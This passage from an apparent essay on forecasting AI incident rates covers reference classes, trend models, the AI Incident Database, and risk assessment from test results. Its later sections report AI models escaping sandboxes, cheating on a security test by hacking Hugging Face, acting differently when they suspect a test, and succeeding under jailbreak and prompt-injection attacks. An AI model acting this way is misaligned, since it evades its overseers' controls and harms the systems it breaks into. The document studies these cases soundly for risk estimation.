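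These rates depend on which events chroniclers recorded. Of the 85 events, 80 happened after the year 0, with 29 in the first fifteen centuries and 51 in the five since. The recorded rate is about five times higher in the later period. Steinhardt thinks reporting bias is very likely, because even famines appear to become more frequent, although better farming should have made them rarer. Smaller catastrophes may be missing too. The inverse relationship predicts a 0.1% event about once in five years, but the lists contain fewer than half as many as predicted.

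None of the strict catastrophes was a technological accident, even though people have invented many technologies. This is some evidence against an AI catastrophe. Steinhardt nevertheless expected AI to add ten percentage points to the 5% chance over 25 years. He reasoned that AI resembles the things that did cause catastrophes, because it can copy itself like a pathogen, and AI systems could coordinate and seek power like armies. He may be right, but the ten points are his judgment about AI and don't come from the historical count, which supplied only the 5%.

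The class is also useless for judging the risk of smaller disasters. An event that killed 0.1% of humanity today would kill about eight million people, so these lists can't help an insurer estimate the chance that an AI incident kills 50 people.

### How to average several classes

Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects reference classes specifically for superhuman AI, including newly intelligent species, other alleged threats of human extinction, earlier inventions, existing AI systems and defective consumer products. The average chance of human extinction within fifty years ranged from about 0.005% for other alleged threats to 6.7% for new species, a difference of more than a thousandfold.

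The method of averaging can matter just as much. With the same estimates and weights, the share of available resources that a newly superintelligent species takes over within fifty years is estimated at 5.99% using the weighted arithmetic mean and 0.0141% using the weighted geometric mean, a difference of a factor of about 425. These percentages are shares of resources, not probabilities of catastrophe.

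The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. For the geometric mean, Freitas-Groff converted each estimate p into odds, p/(1 − p), averaged the logarithms of the odds, and converted the result back into a probability. The largest estimates dominate the arithmetic mean, while the geometric mean depends heavily on how small the smallest ones are. The estimates ran from 50% down to 7.72 × 10⁻¹¹. With equal weight on just these two, the arithmetic mean is 25% and the geometric mean is 0.0009%. If the smaller estimate were a hundred times larger, the arithmetic mean would barely change, but the geometric mean would be ten times higher. A single estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced zeros with the next-lowest estimate.

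Many of the small estimates aren't independent observations. For example, about 50% of large animal species died out shortly after humans arrived. Freitas-Groff divided this by eight, because there are eight species of great ape and the others caused no known extinctions, which gives 6.25%. Dividing by 450 for all primates gives 0.11%. The arithmetic mean of these three numbers is 19% and the geometric mean is 4%. All three numbers rest on the same fact about humans and differ only because of opinions about which animals resemble us.

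The right average depends on what the weights mean. If they express the probability that each class is the right guide, the arithmetic mean follows from the rules of probability. A one-in-ten chance that AI belongs to a class with a 50% risk adds five percentage points to the estimate, however safe the other classes are. The geometric mean makes more sense for combining several rough estimates of the same quantity, each wrong by some unknown factor. A forecaster who is unsure which class applies should therefore use the arithmetic mean, and should expect most of the argument to be about how much weight to give the riskiest class.

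A long period without the event can help settle which reference class to use, since it counts against classes that made an early event likely. Davidson gives an example that starts with equal weights on first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. Because nobody built AGI between 1956 and 2020, the weights shift to 7%, 36% and 56%. This shift lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 9.5% to 5.4%.

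### Partial pooling

*Partial pooling* estimates a separate rate for each reference class, using data from all of them. It is a compromise between choosing one class, which discards the data in the others, and merging them all, which assumes that they have the same rate. It uses a *hierarchical model*, in which each class has its own rate and all the rates come from a shared distribution. The estimates for classes with few data move furthest towards the common mean.

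Suppose the shared distribution is a gamma distribution that acts like a events in b years of observation, so its mean is m = a/b. A class with S events in T years then has the estimate

(S + a)/(T + b) = w × S/T + (1 − w) × m, where w = T/(T + b).

The weight w on the class's own rate grows with the class's exposure. The formula has the same form as Kahneman and Tversky's correction for book sales, with w in place of the correlation.

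The hospital in the first section had to choose between a leak rate of 10%, based on one leak among ten hospital agents, and 2%, based on 12 leaks among 600 agents in all industries. Suppose the 600 are the ten hospital agents, 200 bank agents and 390 retail agents, each observed for a year. Let the common mean be 2% and b be 100 agent-years, so a = 2.

| Industry | Agent-years | Leaks | Own rate | Weight on own rate | Pooled estimate |
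|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 10 | 1 | 10% | 9% | 2.7% |
| Banks | 200 | 2 | 1% | 67% | 1.3% |
| Retailers | 390 | 9 | 2.3% | 80% | 2.2% |

The hospital estimate falls from 10% to 2.7%, because one leak among ten agents is weak evidence that hospitals differ from banks and retailers. The estimates for banks and retailers barely move. If the hospital agents had leaked nothing, the hospital estimate would be 1.8% instead of zero.

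The result depends on b, which expresses how similar the industries are. With b at 100, the true rates have a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points around the 2% mean. If the industries differ much more than that, b might be 10, and the hospital estimate would be 6%. If they are nearly identical, b might be 1,000, and the estimate would be 2.1%. With dozens of classes, an analyst can estimate b from how much the observed rates vary. Three classes provide too little data to do this well, so here b is mostly a judgment, though people can at least discuss it.

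Pooling also assumes that the analyst has no prior reason to expect one class to be worse than another. If hospitals give agents access to far more sensitive systems than shops do, pulling the hospital agents' rate towards the retail rate is a mistake. The analyst still has to decide which classes to pool. Adding hospital software in general, with 20 leaks among 10,000 systems, lowers total leaks divided by total exposure to 0.3%. Using that as the common mean, with b still at 100, cuts the hospital agents' estimate from 2.7% to 1.2%.

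### Choosing the class that suits

The most common complaint about borrowed priors is that people can choose whichever comparison suits them. A vendor will compare its agent to ordinary office software, a campaigner will compare it to an invasive species, and both will say that history supports their estimates.

Critics call the resulting exchange "reference-class tennis". Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are clearly more plausible than others, and that the spread among them is informative because it shows which comparison a high or low estimate depends on. For superhuman AI, the high estimates rely heavily on what humans did to other animals, so anyone who rejects that comparison can discard those estimates.

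An analyst can also reduce the freedom by fixing the classes, their weights and the averaging rule before calculating anything, and by publishing the estimate from each class next to the total. This won't stop a biased analyst from drawing up a biased list, but it makes later changes visible. Davidson's check on breakthroughs is useful here too. A regulator with a list of fifty kinds of AI disaster might expect at most one of them to happen in the next twenty years. The average yearly chance per kind can then be no more than 1 in 1,000, and a set of borrowed rates with a much higher average needs revision.

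In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo objected instead that people had begun to use the phrase for trend extrapolation, deference to experts, intuitive corrections for bias, and the feeling that a claim sounds too much like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. The evidence for the outside view comes from reference classes, so it doesn't support the other methods. Kokotajlo recommended dropping the phrase and naming the method used. He also rejected the claim that forecasters must take the outside view of AGI because nobody has seen it arrive. He thought the lack of precedent was a reason not to, since the method works best when there are many past cases.

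A critical reviewer of the essay replied that people misuse many good concepts, and that remembering to take the outside view had often improved the reviewer's own predictions. The reviewer wanted people only to say more precisely what they mean. Kokotajlo called that recommendation sensible but stood by his stronger one. Another reader thought the distinction was worth keeping because it separates reasoning based on patterns from reasoning based on mechanisms.

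His stricter vocabulary is worth adopting for AI incidents. He reserves "reference class" for a large sample of closely similar cases and calls anything looser an analogy. His examples of proper use include Davidson's classes, though some of them contain few cases. By that standard, the extinction of large animals after humans arrived and the famines and wars in Steinhardt's lists are analogies for AI. They can still inform a prior, but an insurer should trust them much less than a record of leaks from 600 similar agents.

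### Whether a "first trial" means anything

Other critics reject the idea of repeated trials with a constant chance of success. Inventors in ancient Greece had no chance of making an electric light bulb, however many years they spent on it, but by the late nineteenth century success was close to inevitable, so no single probability describes both periods. Similarly, an AI system that can't write working code can't break into a company's network, so years without such a break-in are little evidence about a system that can write working code.

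Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic but doubts that it affects his results much. With one virtual success, choosing p = 1/30 gives the event an even chance of happening within 29 years. A forecaster can start from that statement without considering the first year separately. He also compared his formula with models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. Those models gave much lower probabilities in the early years, but after a few decades the two approaches differed by no more than a factor of two. This is a reasonable defense for AGI, which researchers had pursued for 64 years when he wrote. It is weaker for incidents involving AI agents, because agents are still in their early years, when the two approaches differ most.

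The usual remedy is to start counting only when the event becomes possible. For AGI, Davidson considered moving the start from 1956 to 2000, around when computing power comparable to a human brain first became affordable. This raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 12% to 19% if p is 1/50, but leaves it at 1.5% if p is 1/1000. The start date also matters more at higher p for a hospital whose software has leaked nothing in 20 years but has included AI agents for only the last two. If p is 1/30, the chance of a leak next year is 2% counting all 20 years and 3.1% counting only the last two. If p is 1/300, it is 0.3% either way.

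## Letting the rate change: trends, exposure and discounting old data

A forecaster can avoid choosing a start date by letting the rate change over time. On this view, AI's own recent record is the best reference class for AI incidents, because it reflects the systems, users and safeguards that will produce next year's incidents. The longer records of aircraft and chemical plants do not. Conditions were different in the older years of the AI record, but statisticians have standard ways to give those years less weight or to fit a trend through them. For common incidents, the record also grows by hundreds of entries a year, so a forecaster can soon find out whether a model works, which isn't possible with a prior borrowed from the history of famines.

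### Time or use

The first decision is how to measure exposure. Suppose a company's AI agents have caused no incident in three years, while their use doubled each year from 1 unit to 2 and then 4, and will reach 8 next year. With one virtual event, measuring exposure in calendar time gives a 1 − 3/4 = 25% chance of an incident next year. Measuring it by use gives a chance of 1 − 7/15, or 53%, because only 7 of the 15 units are in the past.

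If use keeps doubling every year, more years without an incident barely lower the estimated chance of one in the next year. After ten such years, past use totals 1,023 units and the next year will add 1,024, so the chance is still 50%.

Use is a better measure of exposure than calendar time if each unit carries the same risk, but safeguards may improve. Suppose developers halve the risk per unit every year. Every year then carries the same total risk, because four units in the third year are as risky as one unit in the first, and the estimate returns to 25%. Someone who counts calendar years therefore assumes that safeguards improve exactly as fast as use grows.

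The right measure also depends on how the harm comes about. If a chatbot occasionally gives dangerous advice at random, each conversation is a new chance of harm. If the danger is a hidden flaw that every copy of a model shares, running more copies in the same conditions mostly repeats the same test, so it makes more sense to count model releases. A company that releases one model a year would then be back at 25%.

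Measuring by use also requires a forecast of next year's use. In the example, the chance of an incident is 42% if use grows to 5 units and 70% if it grows to 16.

### Giving old data less weight

*Discounting* reduces the weight of older years gradually, whereas dropping old years gives full weight to a year just inside the cutoff and none to the year before it. The forecaster picks a factor below one and multiplies each year's count and exposure by it once for every year that has passed since.

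Suppose a kind of incident happened 1, 2 and 6 times in three successive years, with exposure measured in calendar time. With equal weights, the forecast for the fourth year is 9/3 = 3. With a factor of one half, the weights are 1/4, 1/2 and 1, and the forecast is

(1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 2 + 1 × 6) ÷ (1/4 + 1/2 + 1) = 7.25/1.75, or about 4.1.

A forecaster who discounts old incidents must also discount the exposure from the same period. Otherwise the calculation counts the old years in full but only part of their incidents, and the estimated rate is too low.

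One drawback of discounting is that it limits how much a clean record can reassure anyone. With a yearly discount factor of one half, even a century of data counts as no more than two years. If one virtual event is included at full weight, the estimated chance of an incident next year can never fall below one in three. With a factor of 0.9, the record counts as at most ten years, and the lowest possible estimate is about 9%.

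The other drawback is that discounting responds to a trend but doesn't project it forward, because a weighted average can't exceed the highest annual count on record. If incidents have doubled every year for a long time, weights that halve with each year of age give a forecast of about two-thirds of last year's count, which is a third of what another doubling would bring.

Forecasters can choose the factor by checking which one would have predicted past years best, but this hardly works with counts of 1, 2 and 6. Every factor gives the same forecast for the second year because there is only one earlier year to average, so only the third year can distinguish between them. With one virtual event, the chance of exactly six incidents in the third year would have been 2.3% under equal weights, 3.4% under halving weights, and 5.5% using only the latest year. Someone who began with equal confidence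 in the three methods should now give them about 20%, 31% and 49%. This mild preference for discounting old data quickly is based on a single observation.

The nine incidents don't even establish that the rate changed. With a constant rate, one of the three years would contain at least six of the nine about 13% of the time. The factor therefore has to come mostly from judgment about how quickly the technology, its users and its safeguards change. A forecaster who would trust last year's rate at most half as much as this year's should use a factor of about one half and also show the forecast with a factor of 0.8.

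### Fitting a trend

A forecaster who expects growth to continue can fit a line through the logarithms of the counts. For counts of 1, 2 and 6, the fitted number of incidents grows by a factor of about 2.4 per year, reaching about 14 in the fourth year.

*Poisson regression* does something similar but takes into account that small counts are noisy. It assumes that

log(expected count) = α + β × year,

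so that the expected count is multiplied by e^β each year, and it chooses the α and β under which the recorded counts are most probable. It can also handle a year with no incidents, which has no logarithm. Here it finds growth by a factor of 2.6 per year and predicts 15 incidents.

| Method | Forecast for year four | What it assumes about the future |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 3 | The rate equals the average of all three years |
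| Halving weights | 4.1 | The rate is close to that of recent years |
| Straight line through the counts | 8 | Each year adds the same number of incidents |
| Straight line through the logarithms | 14 | Each year multiplies incidents by the same factor |
| Poisson regression | 15 | The same, with less trust in small counts |

The highest forecast is five times the lowest, and both are consistent with the data. In the Poisson regression, the usual 95% interval for the yearly growth factor runs from 0.97, a slight decline, to 6.9, which gives forecasts of about 3 to 54 incidents for the fourth year.

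Forecasters can add exposure to the regression:

log(expected count) = log(exposure) + α + β × year.

Now β measures the change in incidents per unit of use. If use was 1, 2 and 4 units in the three years, incidents per unit were 1, 1 and 1.5, and the regression estimates growth of 30% per year instead of 160%. If use doubles again to 8 units, the forecast is still 15, but if use rises only to 5 units, it falls to about 10. A forecaster who thinks the risk per unit hasn't changed would use the overall rate of 9/7 and predict 10 incidents with 8 units, or 6 with 5. This makes the forecast easier to discuss, because people can debate growth in use and the safety of each use separately.

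### Incidents that come in clusters

The Poisson distribution assumes that incidents are independent, so its variance equals its mean. One flawed release or one widely copied scam can cause many incidents at once, which makes the counts vary more. The *negative binomial distribution* allows for this with a variance of μ + αμ², where μ is the expected count and α here measures clustering. With ten expected incidents and α = 0.5, the chance of at least 20 is 11%, compared with 0.3% under the Poisson distribution. Both distributions have the same average, so the choice matters mainly to people who must prepare for a bad year, such as insurers.

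Incidents don't always cluster strongly. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compares the Poisson and negative binomial models on a sparse AI incident series covering 128 months, of which 57% had no incidents and none had more than four. The variance was only about 1.2 times what the Poisson model implies, and the negative binomial fitted hardly any better. The excess variance had been larger in an analysis that used report dates instead of incident dates, so some of the apparent clustering probably came from the timing of news coverage.

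The negative binomial model also showed growth of 44% per 37 months, or about 12% per year (95% interval 3% to 22%), but a straight-line fit showed no clear trend. The two fits aren't directly comparable. Still, if the answer depends on which curve is fitted, even ten years of data don't settle whether a rare kind of incident is becoming more common.

*Modeling Sparse and Bursty Vulnerability Sightings* (2026) reports a similar experience in computer security, with counts of observed activity related to known software flaws. For the most frequently sighted flaws, Poisson regression gave better forecasts than standard time-series methods, which can predict negative counts. It still performed poorly when data were scarce, and the results showed general trends more than precise numbers.

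### Growth that levels off

Exponential growth in incidents can't continue forever, because eventually everyone who wants to use AI will be using it. A *logistic curve* starts out almost exponential and then flattens towards a ceiling. A logistic curve that starts at 1 incident, almost doubles each year at first and has a ceiling of 100 gives 1, 2, 3.9 and 7.5 incidents in its first four years. Pure doubling gives 1, 2, 4 and 8. Nobody could use real counts from those four years to tell which curve incidents were following, yet ten years after the start the logistic curve predicts 91 incidents and pure doubling predicts 1,024.

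The ceiling therefore has to come from outside the incident record, such as from an estimate of how many people will eventually use AI agents. Leaving it out amounts to assuming that the ceiling is too far away to matter during the forecast period.

### A forecast for 2030

Elbashir, Kalupahana and Lübbers (2025) applied several of these methods to the AI Incident Database in a project that began at a 2025 forecasting hackathon hosted by Apart Research, an AI safety organization. They predict that the database will record 6 to 11 times as many incidents per year by 2030.

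They counted incidents by year and used labels from MIT to sort them into seven kinds of risk, such as misinformation and malicious use. They then fitted a Poisson regression to the yearly totals, giving more weight to recent years. Recorded incidents had risen sharply from about 2021, so they added a *hinge*, which allows different growth rates before and after that year. They also prevented the fitted totals from falling from one year to the next. A second model divided each total among the seven kinds of risk and gave extra weight to kinds whose share had recently surged.

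Elbashir and colleagues had incomplete data for 2025, so they scaled up the partial count using the share of a year's incidents that typically falls in the same months. For example, if 70% of a year's incidents usually happen by September, 210 incidents by then suggest a total of 300. This accounts for the remaining months but not for past incidents that editors haven't yet added to the database. The researchers acknowledge this and propose measuring the delay from weekly copies of the database, which go back to March 2021.

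Their median forecast grows by about 44% per year, from 302 incidents in 2025 to 438 in 2026 and 1,902 in 2030. The 90% interval for 2030 runs from roughly 1,250 to 2,500. The multiples of 6 and 11 come from dividing these limits by 215, which the project presents as the figure for 2025 but which is also its total for 2024. Dividing by the 2025 median forecast of 302 instead gives multiples of about 4 and 8.

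To test the method, they predicted 2022, 2023 and 2024 in turn, using only data from before each year. They compared the results with a naive baseline, the average of the previous three years multiplied by the average recent growth rate.

| Year | Recorded | Model's forecast | Model's error | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 91 | 7 | about 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 29 | 21 |
| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 11 | 55 |

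The model's average error was 15.7 incidents and the baseline's was 26.4. But the baseline was closer in two of the three years, and the model's average was better only because of 2024, when incidents surged. The test was also slightly too easy, because Elbashir and colleagues placed the hinge at 2021 after seeing what followed. A forecaster at the end of 2021 couldn't have known that the faster growth would last.

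The test of the intervals is weaker still. A 90% interval should contain the actual count nine times out of ten. Elbashir and colleagues raised a setting for uncertainty about growth until the intervals contained all three counts, after a lower setting had missed the 2023 count. Even without this adjustment, three successes would tell us little, because intervals that are right only 70% of the time would contain all three counts about a third of the time.

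The intervals in these tests were also wide, spanning about 1.7 times the number of incidents, or about 340 for a year with 200 incidents. Yet the interval for 2030 spans only two-thirds of its median forecast. Uncertainty should be greater five years ahead than one year ahead, so the published range for 2030 is probably much too narrow.

### Results for 2025 and 2026 so far

The model forecast 302 incidents for 2025, its first real test, and was again too low, even though it used data from part of that year. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT’s presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* (2026) gives an early count of 346. Help Net Security reported 362 in April 2026, which makes the forecast 17% too low.

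The total for 2025 has kept growing since then. Atherton lists the entries that editors added between May and July 2026, and 37 of the first 122 describe incidents from 2025. They would bring that year's total to about 400, so the forecast looks worse as editors add more incidents from 2025.

The model's forecast by kind of risk was less accurate than its forecast of the total. It predicted that malicious use would fall from 83 incidents in 2024 to 76 in 2025, but the early count for 2025 included 132 cases of fraud, which is only one part of malicious use under MIT's labels. The two sources classify incidents differently, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, fraud and targeted manipulation made up a larger share of incidents each year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell. A single growth rate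 for all incidents can't represent both trends.

The forecast for 2026 was 438 incidents. In mid-November, the newest entry on the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page was Incident 1828, so editors had added about 500 entries since the start of the year. Many of those entries describe older events. Of the 122 entries in Atherton's list, 72 have 2026 dates. If the same share holds for all 500, the database contained about 295 incidents from 2026 by mid-November. To match the forecast, editors would have to add another 140 or so, including incidents from the last six weeks of the year and earlier ones added late. This is quite possible, given how many incidents from 2025 they added in one quarter of 2026.

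Editors have been adding entries faster. They added 101 from August to October 2025, the period of an earlier roundup by Atherton, and 210 in the three and a half months to mid-November 2026. But some of the increase may come from targeted searches such as the one for Kosovo cases. Atherton ran similar searches in Balkan news sources between February and April 2026.

The forecast for 2030 therefore also depends on how much work the editors can do. To record 1,902 incidents in a year, they would need to add about 475 per quarter, over three times the 148 they added from May to July 2026. Elbashir and colleagues note that a single person compiled about half of the database's reports.

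### When the trend breaks

The main objection to these forecasts is that an exponential curve fitted to a few years of data assumes that whatever drove the growth will continue. Better safeguards, a shortage of new users or a change in how people report incidents can break the trend, usually without any earlier sign in the counts.

This happened with *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a list of cyberattacks in which the attackers reportedly used AI. It contains 5 for 2023, 27 for 2024 and 80 for 2025. A straight line through the logarithms of these counts would have predicted about 354 for 2026, and a Poisson regression about 285. The count was 177 by November 17, a pace of roughly 200 for the year. Late additions will raise the total, but very many would be needed to reach either forecast. Methods that don't assume exponential growth would have predicted too few. A straight line through the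 counts gives 112, and a weighted average in which each year counts half as much as the next gives 54.

Rates can also rise faster than past trends suggest. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) forecasts how many software vulnerabilities will be added to the public CVE catalog each year. It has decades of data and far larger counts than any AI incident database. In February 2026 it predicted a median of 59,427 for the year, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673 (Infosecurity Magazine, *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*, 2026). In June it raised the forecast to about 66,000. One count passed 100,000 on November 13 (Cornelißen, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026), compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025.

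The June update used several months of new data and was still far too low. At the November pace, the year would end with about 115,000 entries, just inside the February interval. Only readers who ignored the range and looked just at the median were badly misled. FIRST had said in February that 70,000 to 100,000 was "entirely possible" (Computer Weekly, 2026).

Much of the surge came from changes in how people find and record vulnerabilities, rather than from software suddenly becoming much less secure. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) names AI tools that search code for flaws as the main cause, and adds that two organizations had expanded their cataloging and filled in old records. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, attributes the excess in the first four months almost entirely to two organizations that had scaled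 up. Gamblin measures that excess against a February forecast of 43,757, well below the published median. AI incident counts could jump in the same way if a law required companies to report incidents or if an AI system took over the search for them.

Elbashir and colleagues accept much of this objection. They acknowledge that their model forecasts only recorded incidents, not all harm, that it ignores future policy, and that incidents should level off once AI is fully adopted. They expect the European Union's AI Act to raise recorded incidents at first, through better detection, and to reduce severe failures later. They reply that the model is meant for the near term and that forecasters should refit it as new data arrive. They also argue that a model that captures acceleration is useful even if a simpler one does better in stable years, because forecasts matter most when the world is changing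 quickly.

This is a good defense of forecasting one year ahead. The model's forecasts were too low in all four years from 2022 to 2025, so they haven't yet shown the overestimation that critics of exponential curves expect. The model also came much closer than the naive baseline in 2024, when a forecast was most useful. But refitting every year doesn't make the 2030 forecast reliable, because that forecast needs the same growth rate to last for five years. The model's design also rules out a decline. An insurer could reasonably use the model, with a wider interval than the published one, to plan for next year's volume of minor claims, but should not use it to price a policy that runs until 2030.

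The model also can't help much with severe incidents, since a trend in hundreds of deepfake scams is weak evidence about the chance that an AI agent shuts down a hospital. Forecasters could fit a separate trend to severe incidents, but they would again have only a handful of events, like the nine that allowed any forecast from 3 to 54.

According to @IT's *AIが脆弱性を掘り起こし過ぎる時代へ FIRSTがCVE予測を6万6000件に上方修正* (2026), FIRST concluded in its June update that forecasts based only on past counts are becoming inadequate, and that forecasters also need to model what AI systems can do.

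## Estimating from causes, capabilities and test results

Past counts are a poor guide to events that AI systems have only just become able to cause. If earlier agents lacked the skill to carry out a break-in, their years without one are no evidence of how the first agent with that skill will behave. Giving recent years more weight doesn't help if agents lacked the skill then too. Evidence about what a new system can do and tends to do is more informative.

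Developers can test a new model before release, when it has no incident record. The results can change a lot between models. Punto Informatico's *Claude Opus 5.5 non attaccherà nessuna azienda* reports that, in about 2,000 test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to get around its instructions 85% less often than Claude Opus 5, a model two months older. If incidents fell in proportion, a rate taken from the older model's record would be almost seven times too high. For a change in the other direction, the blogger thezvi notes in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI's score on a test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in other text fell from 99.8% for GPT-5.4 to 96.3% for GPT-5.5. Failures therefore rose 18-fold, although thezvi thought 99.8% was too high for a realistic test.

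This approach is a form of the inside view, which Kahneman and Tversky distrusted because people imagine one story and overlook the many small ways it could go wrong. Defenders of the approach can answer that engineers have a method for listing those ways and combining their probabilities.

### Splitting an event into steps

The method is called *probabilistic risk assessment*, and nuclear engineers use it to estimate the chance of each sequence of events that could damage a reactor core. It became prominent during the Apollo space program, according to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025). It suits events too rare to count. For example, aviation standards can require the chance of a catastrophic failure to be below one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, an airline would need three billion flight hours without a catastrophe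 to show this from experience alone.

An analyst writes down each pathway to an accident, estimates the probability of each step given the steps before it, and multiplies those probabilities. The analyst then adds the results for all the pathways. The estimates for each step can come from tests, equipment records or experts, including forecasts that apply only if a particular scenario occurs.

Take the hospital agent that books appointments. One way it could leak patient records within a year is through a malicious email (the numbers are invented):

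| Step | Probability, given the steps above |
|---|---|
| An attacker sends the agent an email with hidden instructions | 20% |
| The agent follows the instructions | 5% |
| The hospital's filter fails to stop the outgoing records | 10% |

The product is 0.1%. In another pathway, staff mistakenly give the agent access to the wrong folder (2%), the agent attaches records from that folder to a routine email (10%), and the filter misses them (50%). This also comes to 0.1%, so the total is about 0.2%. The hospital can also see that a better filter would reduce the risk from both pathways, which it couldn't learn from a count of past leaks.

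### Dependent steps and missing pathways

The most common mistake is to multiply probabilities as if the steps were independent. The hospital's filter might miss 10% of leaks overall, but if it uses the same language model as the agent, a text that fools the agent will often fool the filter too. If that happens 60% of the time, the first pathway's probability is 0.6% instead of 0.1%.

The error from treating steps as independent grows with the number of steps. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a security test. The attack needed at least three previously unknown software vulnerabilities, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026). An analyst who gave the models a 1% chance of finding each one, and treated the three as independent, would have put the chance of finding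 all three at one in a million. But a model that can find one such vulnerability can probably find others. If the chance is 1% for the first and 50% for each of the other two, the estimate is 0.25%, which is 2,500 times higher.

Dependence between attempts has the opposite effect when one success is enough. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Extrapolating from the single-attempt rate as if attempts were independent gives 38% for ten, which is close to the measured rate, and 99% for a hundred, which is much too high. This is probably because some targets resist however often an attacker tries, so failures are correlated.

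Missing pathways always make the total too low. If the hospital's analyst overlooks a pathway with a 1% chance, the estimate is 0.2% when it should be 1.2%. This is a serious problem when estimating risks from AI agents, which look for their own ways around obstacles. AI executives told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that models often get past guardrails with techniques a human may never have thought of. Analysts can partly correct for this by checking what share of recent incidents followed a pathway that earlier analyses had listed. If only half did, doubling the total is a reasonable first correction.

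### Adapting the method to AI

Nuclear engineers can look up how often a type of pump fails. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that nobody can do this for a modern AI system, because it doesn't divide into components with known failure rates. Further training or a new release can also change its behavior between assessments.

They therefore ask assessors for a band instead of a precise probability, typically one order of magnitude wide, such as 1% to 10%. Tables with concrete reference points help assessors choose bands for likelihood and severity. Assessors split a scenario without precedent into parts they can judge separately, and write down the evidence, assumptions and uncertainty at each step. They also use test results and data from comparable systems in the assessment.

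Multiplying the bands widens them quickly. If three steps each have a probability between 1% and 10%, the product of their probabilities is between one in a million and one in a thousand. If every value within a band is equally likely on a logarithmic scale and the errors are independent, the middle 90% of the results still spans a factor of about 46.

To find more pathways to harm, assessors work through a catalog of the system's capabilities, specialized knowledge, means of acting and the areas of life it could affect. For each item, they assume the highest level the system could plausibly reach, hold the others fixed and ask what new harm becomes possible. They also look for harm the system could cause by performing a task competently, such as an agent breaking into a company to finish its task. An analyst who looks only for malfunctions would miss such cases.

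Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over precision, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question", which makes sense for a regulator deciding which risks to study first. An insurer can't set a premium from a range that spans a factor of 46, but can at least see which step needs better data.

### From a test result to an incident rate

The simplest causal estimate has three factors:

incidents = runs × chance of the behavior per run × chance that the behavior causes harm.

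*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) uses a similar formula for financial loss. The expected loss per decision is the chance of a failure, times the chance that the failure leads to harm, times the average size of the harm. The formula assumes that harm occurs only after a failure, and that giving a system more autonomy doesn't change how often it fails. The second assumption is false if, for example, companies test their most autonomous systems more carefully.

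Their main example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after installing faulty software. They set the loss equal to the chance of failure × 0.9 × $500 million, and infer that the chance of failure was 98% per installation. This is a mistake because the formula gives the average loss over all installations, including those that go well, while $440 million was the loss from one that failed. The loss would have been just as large if only one installation in a thousand failed. A single disaster is good evidence of how bad such events can be, but weak evidence of how often they happen.

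The formula is still useful for comparing safeguards. Srivastava and Sah suppose that closer human oversight would have cut the chance of harm after a failure from 0.9 to 0.15. Expected losses would then fall by 83%, whatever the chance of failure.

For AI agents, tests can supply the middle factor. Mills, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox, a closed test environment, in 1.5% of runs. Suppose a company runs a million agent tasks a month, and one escape attempt in 10,000 causes harm. Simple multiplication gives 15,000 attempts and 1.5 harmful incidents a month.

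But the tests were adversarial, since the model couldn't complete its task without escaping. If only one ordinary task in a thousand has this feature, and the model never tries to escape during the others, the company should expect 15 escapes a month and one harmful incident in about 55 years. The formula should include a fourth factor, the share of real runs that resemble the test, which developers can estimate only by studying how people use their systems. iXBT's *OpenAI и Anthropic расследуют уже десятки тысяч инцидентов с поведением ИИ-моделей* (2026) adds that the tests ran without the standard safeguards. Anthropic rated every case as low severity because the model crossed a weak boundary, changed nothing, stopped and reported what it had done.

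Test rates can also be too low. iXBT reports that in another simulation, Opus 5.5 received what looked like login details for a public software registry. It took potentially harmful actions in about half of the runs and suspected a test in a third of them. If it took such actions in 30% of the runs where it suspected a test and 60% of the others, the overall rate would be 50%, but 60% would be the better estimate for real use. Test rates could instead be too high if a model is more reckless when it thinks the situation isn't real.

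Choosing a test is a version of the reference class problem, because different tests can move the estimate for the same model in opposite directions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that, without production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. An insurer worried about criminals who use agents should raise its estimate for this model, while one worried about agents that exceed their instructions should lower it.

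The estimated rate also depends on the denominator. Anthropic's first search for real break-ins by its models found six runs among 141,006 security tests, or one in 23,500, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a later search of about 481 million transcripts of many kinds found four incidents in total, or one per 120 million transcripts. An insurer covering security tests should start from the higher rate, because most of the other transcripts offered little opportunity for a break-in.

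### Extrapolating from thousands of tests to millions of uses

Some behaviors are too rare to appear in tests. If a developer tries 1,000 queries without a bad answer, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.3% on the rate. That would still allow 3,000 bad answers in a million queries.

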